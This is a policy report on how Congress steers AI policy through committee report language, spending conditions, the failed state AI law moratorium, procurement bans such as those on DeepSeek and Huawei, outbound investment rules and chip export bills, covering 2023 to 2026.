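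DoD does not always do what the committees ask. In its draft statement for fiscal 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains that the department's latest request for multiyear weapons contracts suggests it "has not heeded the advice" the committee gave for fiscal 2026. The committee makes the same complaint about long-standing laws on how to request such contracts, so statutory text has apparently not worked much better. On the related problem of late budget details, the committee credits the administration with a modest improvement but increases the pressure by proposing several new reporting requirements.

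Congressional staff rely heavily on committee reports. Gluck and Bressman (2013), in *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, surveyed 137 staff members from both parties and both chambers about how they draft laws. Respondents considered committee reports at least as important as the statutory text in shaping how Congress understands a bill. They used the reports to supervise agencies, explain bills to colleagues, communicate with the public, and set out details they thought did not belong in a statute, such as what a briefing on an AI program should cover.

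The survey also found that reports play different roles in different kinds of legislation, and that appropriations are one of the special cases. This makes sense because a spending bill may give an agency one large sum and leave it to the committee report to explain what the money is for. Respondents were often the people who write reports, so they had some reason to think reports matter. Their answers are good evidence of what committees intend but weaker evidence of what agencies do.

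Agency officials also take this material seriously. In a separate survey, 76 percent agreed that legislative history is generally useful for interpreting statutes, and another 13 percent gave a qualified answer. Many officials probably read a committee report first to learn what Congress wanted, and ask only later, if at all, whether a court could enforce it.

### An AI institute without its own statute

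The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after President Biden's executive order on AI, and placed it inside NIST. No statute created the institute or set its name or size, but NIST already had legal authority for much of its work. The FY2021 NDAA lets NIST support research on measuring AI systems and requires it to maintain the AI Risk Management Framework, which appropriators had also requested in a report.

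The institute's legal position resembles that of the Indian Children's Program in *Lincoln v. Vigil*. Congress gives NIST's research account a large sum and lets NIST divide most of it among laboratories and projects. If the explanatory statement assigns part of that sum to the institute but the statute does not refer to the assignment, NIST still has the final choice under *Lincoln*. The department could close the institute and use the staff for other permitted AI research. A company that had planned to have its models tested there would be unlikely to stop the closure in court.

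For fiscal 2024, the explanatory statement provided a reported $10 million for the institute. This was new support from Congress for an office the executive branch had set up on its own a few months earlier. The figure mattered mainly because NIST would have to explain itself to the appropriators if it spent much less. It also gave NIST's managers a number to cite when others sought the money for different projects.

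The full-year continuing resolution for fiscal 2025 came with no new explanatory statement for NIST. The resolution also did not make the $10 million a legal requirement, because the figure had been a direction and not a term of the law. NIST could keep supporting the institute at about the same level, and the committees presumably still expected it to. A full-year stopgap therefore leaves such an office with old, nonbinding expectations just when a new administration may want to change it.

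| Fiscal year | How Congress funded NIST | What that meant for the institute or center |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Regular spending law | A reported $10 million in the explanatory statement |
| 2025 | Full-year continuing resolution | No new directions |
| 2026 | Regular spending law | Appropriators could again give NIST directions in a final statement |
| 2027 | Stopgap funding as of early December 2026 | No final full-year amount or directions |

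In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which he could do without a vote in Congress. The new name dropped "safety", and the department put more emphasis on competitiveness and on avoiding burdensome regulation. The center kept much of the institute's technical work. It is the AI industry's main contact in government for testing, and it makes voluntary agreements with developers. It also assesses foreign models and evaluates risks such as AI models helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

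A narrow direction in a report might have made it harder for the department to change the center's priorities. If appropriators had said the money was for research on particular dangers, the department would have had to explain the change, though it could still have made it. A statute that named the center and listed its duties would have left Lutnick less choice.

In 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, which would have established the institute in law. The House Science Committee approved a bill for a similar center under another name. Neither became law before that Congress ended, and their sponsors faced the same shortage of floor time as the CREATE AI Act's sponsors. As with the research resource, a statute would not have guaranteed a budget.

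Congress could also protect the center's budget without passing a separate bill. A clause in NIST's appropriation could require the agency to spend $10 million on the center "in accordance with the explanatory statement". That requirement would be binding for the year, but it would normally expire with the money. The appropriators would lose some flexibility, and an administration that disliked the center would have a reason to oppose the clause.

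The House proposal of December 8, 2026, would provide full-year fiscal 2027 funding for only two areas, Congress's own operations and military construction with veterans' programs. NIST would remain on stopgap funding. The proposal's "same effect" clause does not cover the stopgap part, so even the weaker kind of guidance would not apply to the center. Anything House or Senate appropriators have written about the center for fiscal 2027 remains one committee's request until Congress agrees on a regular spending law.

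### What the House defense committee asked for in 2026

The House Armed Services Committee prepared a package of cyber and technology amendments for its June 2026 markup of the FY2027 NDAA. Some would add text to the bill and others to the committee report, and the opening line of each shows which. An amendment from Representative Rich McCormick would insert a new section "in title II" requiring the Army to start testing commercial software that monitors AI systems for security threats. The Army would have to start within 90 days of enactment. This requirement would be legally binding if the section reached the final law.

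An amendment from Representative Brad Finstad is instead written for inclusion "in the report to accompany H.R. 8800". It directs the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, working with the head of US Cyber Command, to brief the House committee by February 4, 2027 on AI tools that stop cyberattacks before they succeed. The briefing should cover what DoD already uses or is evaluating, what the tools add, how useful they are against attackers, and any legal or staffing problems. It should also recommend any new powers or money needed to adopt such tools faster. Requesting that recommendation implies that faster adoption is a good idea, so the committee is encouraging DoD as well as asking it questions.

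McCormick also asked for a briefing on DoD's use of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and on their military value. The Secretary of Defense would provide it in coordination with the CDAO. Representative Ro Khanna asked for a CDAO report on how DoD gathers its workers' views during and after the introduction of AI systems. Neither request would make DoD change its policy. Khanna's could still have some effect if the CDAO found that DoD had no way of gathering workers' views.

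Finstad's briefing would go only to the House committee, so even the Senate committee might not learn what DoD reported unless House staff shared it.

DoD can act on these directions before the NDAA becomes law. A committee can expect the department to start on a briefing as soon as the committee publishes its report, whereas McCormick's Army test cannot begin until a final bill contains it. The package gave DoD until December 1, 2026 to brief Congress on new warhead designs, including the use of AI in modeling them. That date passed while the bill was still under negotiation.

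## Can Congress steer AI policy by attaching conditions to money?

Unlike report language, a funding condition puts particular money at stake, and Congress can use it to influence states, universities and companies as well as agencies. Congress has long used such conditions for computing and chip manufacturing. In 2025 the Senate considered a much more ambitious condition, which would have required states to stop enforcing many AI laws if they wanted certain broadband money. The Senate then voted 99–1 to drop it. Five months later, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to impose a similar condition without a new law.

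### Bans, holds and grant terms

Congress can forbid an agency to spend money for a particular purpose. Since 2013, annual spending laws have barred the Commerce and Justice Departments, NASA and NSF from buying certain computer systems without first assessing the risk of espionage or sabotage. Section 889 of the FY2019 NDAA is stricter and bars agencies from letting grant or loan money go toward telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Officials take spending bans seriously because they can be disciplined for violating them and prosecuted if they do so deliberately.

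Congress can also hold money back until an agency delivers something. In the fiscal 2019 defense spending law, it barred DoD from moving data to JEDI, a planned cloud computing system, until 90 days after the Secretary sent the defense committees a cloud strategy and a plan for tracking cloud spending. The hold would end even if the committees disliked the documents, but the 90 days gave members time to object or write a stronger restriction.

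The third kind of condition is a term in a grant. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, a company that accepts a federal grant for a chip factory must agree not to significantly expand its advanced chip manufacturing in China for ten years. The Commerce Department's 2023 rules generally prohibit building a new plant there or adding more than 5 percent to an existing plant's capacity, with looser limits for older kinds of chips. If a company breaks the agreement, the department can demand the full grant back. The limit doesn't apply to chipmakers that never took a grant, though export controls may still restrict them.

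Grant terms can also shape AI products directly. In July 2026, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA 2026) invited companies to apply for grants to build wireless networks designed around AI. The fund's statute requires applicants to meet open technical specifications, which are meant to let equipment from different suppliers work together. Companies can still build closed designs with their own money.

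These grant terms raised few constitutional problems. Congress wrote them into law, they serve the same purpose as the grants, and companies know the terms before they accept. The 2025 proposal on state AI laws was weaker on all three points by the time the president took it up.

### Why a ban on state laws became a broadband condition

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The moratorium applied to every state, including any that took no federal money. According to Tene's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*, more than 1,000 AI bills were then moving through state legislatures.

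Republicans held 53 Senate seats, short of the 60 votes that most contested bills need, so they were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority. But reconciliation is only for budget matters. Under the Byrd Rule, any senator can object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is merely incidental to its policy, and keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions break the rule. A ban on state AI laws would probably have broken it, because such a ban neither costs nor raises federal money.

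The rule does allow changes to the terms on which the government spends money. Axios (2025) reported that on June 5 the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, released a version that would withhold broadband funding from states that wanted to regulate AI. This version added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion effort that Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. The moratorium could now pass as a condition of that spending. By June 23, according to Axios, the parliamentarian had approved a version that called the moratorium a "temporary pause", though it still lasted ten years.

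The new form also limited how Congress could enforce the moratorium. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025), of the think tank Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), pointed out that the text still read like a direct prohibition. An AI company might have used it to sue a state or to defend itself against a state's lawsuit. Arnold and Bullock thought this would break the Byrd Rule. They argued that the terms of a grant can include a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws, but not new legal rights for companies outside the grant. They recommended making the loss of the new money the only penalty.

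### What a state would have lost by refusing

Senators disagreed about how much money was at stake. NTIA, which runs BEAD, had already committed the original $42.45 billion to the states. The June 5 text would have let NTIA cancel those commitments to any state "not in compliance with" the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025).

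Cruz's office said that the condition was voluntary and that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed it covered only the new $500 million, according to an article reposted on longform.social. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed, using Utah as an example in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. Utah had been promised $317 million but had not yet committed any of it to internet providers, and it had a law requiring businesses to tell customers when they were dealing with generative AI. On Cantwell's reading, Utah could not pass that money on until it agreed to stop enforcing such laws, even if it wanted none of the new $500 million.

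Cantwell led the opposition, but others saw similar problems with the text. LawAI concluded that the power to take money back "clearly and unambiguously" covered all $42.45 billion. Tech Policy Press noted that the drafters could easily have referred only to the new money if that was all they meant.

Under text added in late June, NTIA could take back money over AI laws only from states that had accepted part of the $500 million. A state could therefore refuse the new money and keep its original grant. But a state that accepted even a small share and later enforced an AI law could lose all its BEAD money, according to *The AI moratorium* (Bullock, 2025).

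If Congress had divided the $500 million among the states in the same proportions as the original program, Utah would have received about $3.7 million. To get it, Utah would have had to risk its existing $317 million, about 85 times as much. A state with no interest in regulating AI might have taken that deal, but a state that valued its AI laws had good reason to refuse. The change made the condition easier to defend under Senate rules but removed most of the pressure on states. Broadband Breakfast reported that Cantwell's office still worried that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could force states to take the new money by rejecting broadband plans that left it out.

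| Version | Which states it covered | Money a state could lose |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 2025 | All | None, because the ban did not depend on funding |
| Senate text, early June | Those receiving BEAD money, on critics' reading | All BEAD money |
| Senate text, late June | Those accepting part of the new $500 million | All BEAD money if they accepted; only the new money if they refused |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Those with AI laws that Commerce lists as "onerous" | Their share of about $21 billion left over from building networks |

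### The compromise and the 99–1 vote

Opposition came from both parties. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general objected, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a Senate Commerce Committee release from Cantwell. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told Cruz in May that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules.

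During the last weekend of June, Cruz negotiated a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It would have cut the pause to five years and exempted some state laws, including ones protecting children online and Tennessee's law against copying musicians' voices without their consent. Critics objected that states still could not enforce these laws if they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday night, citing problems with the language, and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the whole provision.

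The Senate voted after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, July 1. Only Senator Thom Tillis voted to keep the provision (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). The 99–1 result exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove the text once the deal had collapsed. Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out, and one of the moratorium's critics also thought it still had a chance hours before the vote. Blackburn's decision therefore probably mattered more than the final count suggests.

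### The same idea by executive order

Supporters also failed to get preemption into the FY2026 NDAA. Trump announced an executive order on the subject the morning after the bill's final text came out, according to StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill*.

Trump signed the order on December 11. It gives the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws (Federal Register, 2025). Within the same 90 days, NTIA must issue a notice making states with such laws ineligible, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", for BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, which are left over after a state has paid for building networks. States had planned to use some of this money to help people get online, but NTIA withdrew its approval of those plans in June 2025, when it also changed the program's rules to favor cheaper technology.

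Another part of the order covers many more programs, requiring agencies to consider whether they can withhold other discretionary grants from states with AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. A state that already has such a law could keep its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant lasts. According to Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, the federal government gives state and local governments about $1 trillion a year, more than a quarter of it in discretionary grants. Bullock expects that agencies could not lawfully withhold most of these discretionary grants, but the order sets no deadline for the agencies' review, so states may not know for a long time which grants are at risk.

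The president cannot cancel a state law by order, and has not tried to here. For the broadband condition, the order relies on parts of the 2021 law that let NTIA approve states' plans and decide which additional uses of the money serve the program's goals. Those parts give NTIA power over what states buy, which is different from power to exclude a state because of an unrelated law. To connect the two, the order requires NTIA to explain how differing state AI rules threaten broadband projects. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously, because a law making AI companies disclose information has no obvious effect on anyone laying cable.

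### What Commerce and the states did in 2026

NTIA missed its March 11 deadline for guidance on non-deployment funding. A few days earlier, its head, Arielle Roth, said the agency needed more time to review comments and hear from state officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In June, Roth promised to issue the guidance that summer.

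On September 3, NTIA instead announced a new round of network building for homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed. It put off guidance on other uses of the money until it knew more about the cost. Michael Santorelli of New York Law School estimated that the round could cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). That would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion of the $21 billion. The order's AI condition applies only to non-deployment money, so spending more on construction leaves NTIA less to withhold over AI laws.

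Neenan (2026) reports in *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations* that states received their lists of possible locations in November and had about three months to settle disputes over them. Bidding can take another 90 days, so NTIA may not know the cost until about May 2027.

A condition meant to put pressure on states with AI laws has become part of a wider dispute over when any state will get its money. The delay has affected states whether or not they regulate AI, and Republicans have complained too. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) quotes Senator Deb Fischer of Nebraska as wanting some of the money for precision agriculture. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that two Republican senators, Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, joined four colleagues on September 30 in pressing for the missing guidance.

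The threat has not stopped states from legislating. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that states were "increasingly" regulating AI six months after the order. They were choosing narrower subjects than before, such as chatbots used by children and AI used by employers. The order may have contributed to this caution, but governors had already vetoed or derailed several broader bills because they thought the bills were too hard on the industry.

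*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Colorado had repealed its AI act, the only state law that Trump's order criticizes by name. The repeal is weak evidence that the funding threat worked, because Colorado's governor, a Democrat, had criticized the act since signing it, and legislators had postponed it months before the order.

California's response to other BEAD conditions suggests that it and other rich states may find it harder to refuse the money than some commentators predicted during the moratorium debate. Advocacy groups urged the state to turn down $1.4 billion because they feared the terms would override state regulations (Neenan, 2026, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*). California accepted the money in November 2026 but insisted that it could still enforce its net neutrality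 rules and its rules requiring phone companies to serve everyone (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). NTIA was not persuaded. A state that objected to an AI condition could also take the money and dispute the terms, but it would risk having to repay the money.

The administration has also opposed state AI laws in court, where its influence does not depend on a state wanting federal money. In August 2026 the Justice Department supported the AI company xAI in its lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

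### Limits on conditional grants

The Constitution lets Congress attach terms to grants even when it might not be able to impose those terms directly. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld 5 percent of certain highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Court said the terms must be clear enough for a state to know what it is accepting, must relate to the purpose of the money, and must not require the state to violate the Constitution. It also said Congress may encourage a state to agree but may not coerce it.

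In 2012, when it reviewed the Affordable Care Act, the Court found for the first time that Congress had coerced the states. States that refused to expand Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, stood to lose all their federal Medicaid money, which made up more than 10 percent of an average state's budget. The Court ruled that the threat of losing so much left states no real choice.

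The Senate's early moratorium text was unclear, and the leaders of the committee that produced it could not agree on which money it covered. The condition was also weakly tied to the purpose of most of the money. A higher drinking age makes highways safer, but a pause on AI laws does little to expand rural internet service. Its defenders could point to a closer connection with the new $500 million, which was partly for AI infrastructure, but the original $42.45 billion was not.

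Coercion would have been harder to prove. Utah's $317 million is a one-time grant equal to about 1 percent of one year's state budget, so the threat looks more like the one in the highway case. But under the early text, the state could have lost money it had already been promised for something else, which was one of the Court's objections to the Medicaid expansion.

The executive order raises a further problem because an agency needs authority from Congress to add a condition. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island struck down immigration conditions that the Transportation Department had added to its grants after a similar executive order. Bullock reports that the court found the department had exceeded its authority under the grant laws, acted arbitrarily and violated the constitutional limits on conditional spending.

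States might find it harder to win a case about BEAD. Congress exempted NTIA's decisions on the program from the general law against arbitrary agency action. It also told courts not to overturn those decisions unless they result from corruption, fraud or misconduct. States could argue that these limits do not protect an agency that acts outside the statute altogether, but Bullock describes this as a narrow exception. NTIA has also given states little to challenge so far, because it has not announced which of them are ineligible.

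A separate GAO opinion may give Congress a way to respond. In December 2025, GAO concluded that NTIA's earlier restructuring notice was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress so that members can vote to overturn them. Cooley's *GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA's BEAD 'Benefit of the Bargain' Rule* (2025) explains that the notice had changed the program's basic requirements. A notice excluding states because of their AI laws would probably count as a rule too. But the president could veto a resolution overturning it, and opponents would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto.

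### When the administration holds back the money

The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits a president's power to leave appropriated money unspent. A president who wants to cancel funding has to ask Congress, and may hold the money for 45 days of congressional session while Congress decides. If Congress does not agree, the agency must release the money. The act also allows some delays for other reasons, such as saving money through efficiency, but a president may not delay funding because he or she dislikes a program. GAO can report violations and sue, though it rarely goes to court.

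A president can get around these protections by proposing a cancellation late in the fiscal year. Suppose Congress gives NIST $10 million to test AI models, to be committed by September 30. If the president proposes in late August to cancel it, the 45 days run past the deadline and the money expires even if Congress never votes on the proposal. The Trump administration used this method on about $4.9 billion in foreign aid in August 2025. GAO considers the method illegal, but the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding most of the money while a lawsuit continued.

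An administration can often change what money pays for while still spending all of it. For example, the IOGAN Act does not set an amount for research on manipulated media or protect any particular project, so NSF could cancel deepfake detection grants in 2025 and still comply by funding other work on the subject. *Lincoln v. Vigil* gives agencies similar freedom to divide a lump sum. Researchers who lose grants can sue, but the Supreme Court made this harder in August 2025. In a case about health research, it indicated that claims over canceled grants generally belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but usually cannot order an agency to restart a program.

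The Commerce Department made a larger change to a NIST chip research program in August 2025, when it moved to take back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, a nonprofit created to run a national semiconductor research center. Natcast's projects included using AI to design radio chips. The department argued that the Biden administration had set up the nonprofit unlawfully. Commerce could still spend the money on chip research, as Congress intended, but researchers who had planned around Natcast had to start again with a different funder.

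Canceled programs can also return. In 2025, the administration canceled funding under the Digital Equity Act, which helps people get online and learn to use the internet. By late October 2026, NTIA was "on track" to open a new round in December, according to *NTIA 'On Track' for December Digital Equity Funding Round* (Neenan, 2026).

Congress can make it harder to withhold money by writing the amounts or a formula into law and keeping the money available until agencies spend it. It did both for BEAD, so the money has not expired despite the delay. But construction costs have risen since last year's bidding, and about half the program's original funding still had no assigned use when NTIA announced its new round in September 2026.

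## How far can these instruments reach private companies and contested questions?

Conditions on grants affect only those who want the money. A defense bill can also reach private companies by setting terms for what the government buys or by regulating them directly. Congress has repeatedly passed purchasing bans on Chinese technology, and the FY2026 NDAA also limits private investment in Chinese AI. But negotiators dropped a rule on AI chip exports from that bill, and a plan to block state AI laws never got into it.

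### Section 889 and the government as a customer

Congress wrote section 889 of the FY2019 NDAA because members feared that China could use telecommunications equipment to spy on or disrupt American networks. The section limits grants and loans and contains two purchasing bans. Since August 2019, agencies may not buy products or services that depend on equipment from Huawei or ZTE, or on certain cameras and radios from three other Chinese companies. Since August 2020, they also may not contract with a company that uses such equipment as an essential part of any system, even if the company uses that system only for work unrelated to the government.

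Suppose a company sells accounting software to the Navy and also runs a warehouse for online shops, and the warehouse network depends on a Huawei router. The first ban applies only to the software, which contains nothing from Huawei. Under the second, the company has to replace the router or give up the contract, even though no Navy data passes through the router.

The second ban covers the company that signs the contract but not its subcontractors, which only have to keep banned equipment out of what they supply. In practice the ban can spread further, because few companies want one network for federal work and another for everything else, and a supplier that hopes to sell to contractors has a reason to drop the equipment too. A company with no federal business can ignore section 889, though other rules may still apply.

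Huawei sued, arguing that Congress had punished it without a trial. A federal judge in Texas dismissed the case in February 2020, reasoning that Huawei had no right to federal contracts and that Congress was deciding how to spend public money. Purchasing bans are therefore fairly safe in court, even when they name particular companies.

Section 889 also came out of a larger dispute over ZTE. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from selling parts to ZTE, which had broken the terms of an earlier sanctions settlement. President Trump agreed to lift the ban in exchange for a $1 billion fine and new management. The Senate then passed a defense bill that would have restored the ban. The White House objected, and negotiators on the final bill dropped the sales ban but kept the purchasing bans.

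Congress used the model again in the FY2023 NDAA, which will bar agencies from buying certain products containing chips from three Chinese makers, starting in December 2027. The sponsors first wanted the ban to also cover contractors' own use of the chips, as section 889 does for telecommunications equipment. After business groups objected, the sponsors dropped that provision and gave everyone five years to prepare. Members readily agreed that the government should not buy the chips, but they disagreed about how far to restrict companies' other business.

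### The DeepSeek bans

The FY2026 NDAA has two bans on AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Section 6604 effectively keeps DeepSeek's app off the intelligence agencies' national security systems, Kraus reports. Section 1532 is broader. It applies across DoD and covers all of DeepSeek's models and those of companies linked to its funder. It also requires the Secretary of Defense to consider restricting AI from several other groups of companies, including those based in an adversary nation and those that support the Chinese military. Because the Secretary only has to consider these further restrictions, the department could end up banning one family of models or most Chinese AI.

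Neither section covers ordinary civilian agencies. A standalone bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced in February 2025 would have banned DeepSeek from devices across the executive branch. The defense bill's bans also restrict private business less than section 889 does. A contractor cannot put a DeepSeek model into a product for DoD, but it stays eligible even if its marketing staff use one for an unrelated customer.

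Keeping an AI model out of a supply chain is harder than keeping out a router. A router has its maker's name on it, but anyone can download DeepSeek's open-weight models, alter them and release the result under another name. Suppose a small American company retrains one to answer questions about truck repairs, and a defense contractor builds the result into a maintenance tool. The contractor may not know where the model came from, and it is debatable how much retraining would make it a different company's model. DoD will probably have to ask suppliers to document the origins of their models, which would affect companies several steps away from the contract.

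Hardware rules spread in the same way. Section 842 of the FY2026 NDAA restricts DoD's purchases of advanced batteries with cells or technology from certain Chinese-linked companies, in phases that begin in 2028, 2029 and 2031. Because the restriction covers batteries inside larger systems, drone makers will have to trace their cells, and Kraus expects that it could change how the military adopts AI-enabled drones and robots, many of which rely on Chinese batteries.

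The House's FY2027 bill would add a similar rule, which LaHood supported. According to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), it would stop DoD from buying non-commercial silicon carbide chips made in China. Silicon carbide is an alternative to ordinary silicon. Congress had not enacted the rule by early December.

Congress can also use purchasing rules to shape how companies do business. Section 1654 of the FY2026 act bars DoD from buying missile interception as a subscription service. Toh reads this as a rebuff to SpaceX and other companies that wanted to own parts of the planned "Golden Dome" missile shield and license their use to the Pentagon. The section does not cover surveillance and targeting software, and Palantir already licenses its Maven Smart System to the Army this way.

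The FY2026 act keeps Chinese AI out of the Pentagon, but it also loosens some requirements on suppliers. The military often has only one possible supplier for an important technology, so it has long required companies to certify their cost data on large contracts. The act raises the threshold for this requirement from $2 million to $10 million and exempts "nontraditional" contractors altogether, a category that Toh says would include many technology companies. These changes can make it harder for the Pentagon to tell whether an American AI company is overcharging.

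### Direct rules for investors

The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, also part of the FY2026 NDAA, restricts Americans' investments in sensitive technologies, including AI, semiconductors and high-performance computing, that are linked to China and other "countries of concern". It applies whether or not the investor has any dealings with the government. Supporters argue that American investors supply Chinese companies with expertise and contacts as well as money, and that some of this helps China's military.

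The act builds on President Biden's executive order of August 2023, which relied on a law that gives presidents broad economic powers in a declared emergency. The Treasury Department carried out the order with regulations that took effect in January 2025. They prohibit some investments and require investors to notify the department of others. Whether an AI investment is prohibited or must be reported depends partly on how much computation went into training the model.

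| The Chinese company's AI system | What an American investor must do |
|---|---|
| Trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Not invest |
| Trained mainly on biological sequence data, with more than 10²⁴ operations | Not invest |
| Designed for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance | At least notify Treasury, and not invest at all if the system is designed exclusively for such a use or the company intends it to be used that way |
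| Trained with more than 10²³ operations, but not in a prohibited category | Notify Treasury |
| Intended for cybersecurity or for controlling robots, but not in a prohibited category | Notify Treasury |

A California venture fund that wants to buy a tenth of a Shanghai start-up would have to find out how the start-up trained its models and who will use them. If its largest model took 10²⁴ operations to train and writes advertisements, the fund can invest but must tell Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal. If training took 20 times as many operations, the fund cannot invest. The rules generally exempt shares that trade on a stock exchange, so a saver can buy shares in a large listed Chinese technology company.

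According to Kraus, the COINS Act gives Treasury clear statutory authority to change these rules. That may matter soon, because the computation used to train a typical model keeps rising, and a threshold that once covered only the most advanced systems may come to cover routine ones. The act also extends the program to more technologies and countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. Treasury is expected to help allies develop similar programs, since a Chinese company that cannot raise money in California may be able to raise it elsewhere.

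Treasury has until mid-March 2027 to write the new regulations. The earlier regulations were still in place when Kraus wrote in February 2026, so the act did not immediately change what investors could do. The act authorizes $150 million a year for two years, about nine times as much per year as Treasury requested in early 2024 to set up such a program. But Congress has to appropriate that money before Treasury can spend it, and Treasury needs staff to read the notices and find the investors who never sent one.

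The act had failed twice before in other forms. In July 2023 the Senate voted 91–6 to add a weaker version to the FY2024 NDAA, which would only have required investors to give notice. Representative Patrick McHenry, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, preferred sanctions on named Chinese companies, and the negotiators left the provision out. In December 2024 congressional leaders included investment limits and the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the year-end spending package, but both were lost when the package collapsed. McHenry had left Congress by the next attempt, and the new chairman, French Hill, helped negotiate an act that contains both investment rules and a power to impose sanctions. The Senate had already supported the weaker version overwhelmingly in 2023, so Hill's agreement was probably the decisive change.

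### The measures that fell out

The GAIN AI Act would have regulated chipmakers directly. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wanted companies such as Nvidia to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and certain other countries. Supporters, including Microsoft, saw this as a way to relieve shortages at home. Nvidia replied that it was not depriving American customers and that the rule would hold back competition abroad.

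The Senate included the measure in the FY2026 defense bill it passed in October 2025. Nvidia then lobbied to remove it, with the White House's support, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Banks later said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. Negotiators left the measure out of the final text. The next day, Trump said Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved customers in China. These chips are more powerful than those it had previously been allowed to sell there.

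The attempt to add preemption to the same bill failed earlier in the process. Neither chamber had passed a defense bill containing it. In November 2025 House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said leaders were considering it, and Trump publicly urged Congress to put a single federal standard for AI in the NDAA or pass it separately. Much of the technology industry supported it. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general and many state legislators wrote to Congress to oppose it, and the Republican governors Ron DeSantis and Sarah Huckabee Sanders also objected. In early December Scalise conceded the NDAA was not the best place for it.

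The Senate had voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill only five months earlier, so members already knew the arguments and had taken positions. The defense bill's managers would have had to fight for a proposal that had little to do with defense. Supporters also had not published agreed text, so it was hard to reassure a governor that a particular state law would survive. Trump then pursued part of the same aim through an executive order.

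The package of AI bills that missed the FY2025 NDAA was much milder. In late 2024, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and colleagues from both parties looked for a year-end bill that could carry several AI measures, including the CREATE AI Act and a bill to establish the US AI Safety Institute in law. More than 60 companies and other organizations, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, had asked Congress that October to make the institute permanent. But Republicans had just won the election, and Trump had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Senator Ted Cruz, the incoming Commerce Committee chairman, was critical of the institute, and House Republican leaders were wary of anything that looked like new regulation. Republicans could also expect to write their own version a few weeks later. The package failed for these political reasons rather than because companies lobbied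 against it.

### The chip rules return

In 2026 chip controls came back in a stronger form. Three bills with sponsors in both parties were set to go into the Senate's defense bill, Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July. Faisal describes what they would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also addresses Chinese companies that use such chips remotely in data centers abroad, and it would give Congress 30 days to block export licenses for other advanced chips.
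- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, to catch smuggling.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, including those of the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

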